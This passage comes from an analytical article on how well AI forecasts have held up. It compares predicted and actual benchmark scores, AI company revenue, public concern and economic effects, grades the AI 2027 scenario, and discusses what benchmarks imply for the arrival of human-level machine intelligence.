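| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts are good, and their errors go both ways, but the FrontierMath result makes them look a little better than they were. OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its model o3 while the survey was still open. The jump surprised the early respondents, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that their median forecast was already too low by the end of 2024. People who answered later knew about the jump and raised their forecasts, so they had to predict only the rest of the rise, from 24% to 41%.

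Forecasters underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was months out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold from there. Epoch AI points out that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

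Cotra came third in the survey, and her errors on revenue and public opinion were in the same directions as the group's. In a review for Planned Obsolescence, she concluded that she had somewhat overestimated progress on benchmarks and greatly underestimated revenue, which she had predicted would be $17 billion. People often assume that forecasters do the opposite, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness.

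Her forecasts for the end of 2026 are now mostly too low. She expected the longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours and gave about a 20% chance of around 40 hours or more. METR's November measurements put the newest models at about a work week, although on a new set of tasks. She was fairly confident that AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad, and AFP reported in July that systems from two Chinese companies had earned full marks. She also thought AI probably couldn't write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would accept, but AI has since solved hundreds of open problems.

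### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared the 18-month records of several kinds of forecaster. Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions AI scientists, economists, industry and policy experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so the comparison includes his own forecasts.

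| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
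| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were more bullish than most people's and still far too low. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, and the top score nearly reached that more than three years early. He did better on time horizons, where six hours still looked about right in October, and on the economy, most of which he had expected to carry on as normal. His one forecast that may prove too high is $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

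He ranks superforecasters and the public lowest and AI experts higher, and he considers AI company leaders only slightly too optimistic. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. This ranking is useful, but it covers one period of fast progress. If progress had stalled, the same forecasting habits would have put the superforecasters first.

Todd traces the misses to two mistakes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the two trends were about 8 and 15 points a year, a forecast halfway between them would have been 7 points too low after two years, or between five and six months of progress at the faster pace. That error is modest, but on a benchmark in the steep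 middle of its S-curve it can mean a very large error in the score.

Todd's other mistake was to treat equal percentage-point gains in scores as equal progress. He had not fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, and much more than going from 10% to 12%. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

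The halfway forecasts may have been reasonable. If the two trends had seemed equally likely, the middle was a sensible single estimate, even though it would prove too high or too low. The problem was that so many forecasters missed in the same direction at once. Their misses on mathematics, programming and time horizons all depended largely on whether the faster trend would hold, so they should count as a few pieces of evidence about forecasters' judgment rather than dozens.

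In mathematics, Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and making new discoveries. The LEAP experts forecast an easier standard, that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem. Their median was about 10% by 2027, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives their figure for 2040 as 60%. A quarter of the experts came much closer than the median, giving at least a 50% chance by 2030.

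Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did anticipate this in 2025, when he said that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

### The predictions that got attention

Bold public predictions have a much worse record than Todd's ranking suggests. *2025 in AI predictions* collects and grades predictions from posts and interviews. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person the next year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another commentator expected an AI agent called Manus to replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. The review grades Musk's prediction as mostly false and the other two as false. Marcus did well in the review with his prediction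 that no single system would complete more than four tasks on a list he had agreed on with another researcher.

As the review acknowledges, people who make striking predictions about next year mostly expect a lot from AI. A collection like this will therefore contain too many optimists, as Armstrong and Sotala's did.

Marking a forecast "false" also leaves out how many years it missed by, which matters when judging forecasts of arrival dates. One of these forecasters gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. That was wrong, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems nine months after the deadline. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey had expected a solution 28 years later than that. Measured by years missed, some of the failed bold predictions were closer than the cautious ones.

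### How closely events have followed AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate coding and then progress to superintelligence during 2027. Its many numerical predictions make it unusually easy to check, and the group has compared them with what happened.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculates the pace of progress for each prediction as a percentage of the pace the AI 2027 scenario expected. If the scenario expected a rise to take nine months and it took 12, the pace is 75%. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of predictions and put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but they considered that a worse guide. With more data, they raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and by August they estimated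 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

The scenario puts its final burst of progress between 21 and 32 months after April 2025. If progress holds steady at 65% of the scenario's pace, the burst would come between 32 and 49 months after that date, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 70% to 90% of the pace, it would start between March and October 2027 and end between spring 2028 and early 2029.

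Results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the leading company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion. Public concern about AI rose much more slowly than predicted, at least in the poll the group had chosen. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The grading is not entirely independent, because the people who wrote the scenario also decided which predictions to count and dropped some older ones.

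Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. That is fair for the first year and a half, and the accuracy is more impressive because many readers had found the scenario absurdly fast. But the scenario was the group's most likely story, with a date earlier than the group's median, so a pace somewhat below 100% of the scenario's is about what the group should have expected.

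The group's own forecasts have moved a lot. In April 2025 its rough median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2028. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, a new model with Lifland's settings gave later dates at the end of that year: May 2031 for the Automated Coder, March 2032 for the Superhuman AI Researcher and July 2034 for superintelligence. By November 2026 the whole group thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

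The date for that milestone moved from 2032 to 2027 in about a year, after METR's report on Anthropic contradicted the group's model. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but a date that moved five years in one year could move a long way again in the next, in either direction. The steady 70% to 90% grade and the shifting dates come from the same people, which suggests that they are better at describing the next 18 months than at estimating how far away the milestones are.

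### Test scores, revenue and the wider economy

Forecasts have been too high or too low depending on whether they predicted AI capabilities, spending on AI, or AI's effects on society.

| What forecasters predicted | Usual result since 2021 |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks and mathematics | Faster than most expected, apart from the 2025 survey |
| AI companies' revenue | Much faster than most expected |
| Use of AI at work | Somewhat faster |
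| Public concern about AI | Slower |
| Employment and economic growth | No large effects, as most expected |

In the 2025 survey, the median respondent predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of the year. The actual figure was about 0.6%. Some respondents who gave much higher numbers had expected AI to take many jobs by then.

Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on growth or employment yet, but this was easy to predict because the economy usually changes little from one year to the next. Their success therefore gives little reason to trust their forecasts for 2035.

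Forecasts of bigger effects haven't reached their target dates. *How fast is AI going to develop?* (Klement) summarizes a 2026 study that asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about three scenarios for 2030. Respondents expected moderate progress in AI to add only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points to yearly economic growth. Even with rapid progress, only the AI industry specialists expected the economy to grow by more than 4% a year. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) describes a survey in which experts also expected a smaller share of people to be working if AI advances quickly.

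The LEAP experts expect AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the level in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* contrasts such forecasts with AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. LEAP's later *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, in the nine months to spring 2026, both groups came to expect faster progress and a greater impact from AI.

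*Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures by itself. A reader objected that this summary misreported the answers. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, criticized the question itself, which made people choose between a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario. A different question might have produced a very different number, as with HLMI and full automation of labor.

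### From a score to an arrival date

The 2025 survey is one of the few sources for checking whether accuracy on benchmarks helps identify whose HLMI forecasts to trust. Epoch AI found no connection between how accurately respondents predicted benchmark scores and when they expected HLMI. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

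One reason is that people can agree on benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's example is Lifland and Ege Erdil, a founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil expects full automation to take decades, mainly because he thinks high test scores are weaker evidence of the ability to do real work than Lifland does. If both correctly predict the same scores, the result doesn't favor either of them. The second International AI Safety Report warns that benchmark results can't reliably predict real-world usefulness, a problem it calls an "evaluation gap", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

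The arrival of HLMI also depends on the last task to be automated. Researchers in the 2016 survey underestimated progress in language and programming and overestimated it in games and robotics. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but in 2023 none could. These errors roughly cancel in an average, but not in a forecast of HLMI, because a machine that proves theorems decades early still can't do every job if it can't fold laundry. Most of the recent underestimates are of progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

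The same forecasting error can therefore imply very different arrival dates. The December 2024 survey put HLMI 18 years away, in 2042. If progress has been twice as fast as the researchers assumed, the new date depends on which kinds of work have sped up. If everything HLMI requires is advancing at double speed, the wait falls to nine years and the date becomes 2033. If only mathematics, programming and other office work have sped up, and physical work is still on its old schedule, the date stays at 2042. If faster AI research soon speeds up robotics as well, the date falls somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from the forecasts scored so far.
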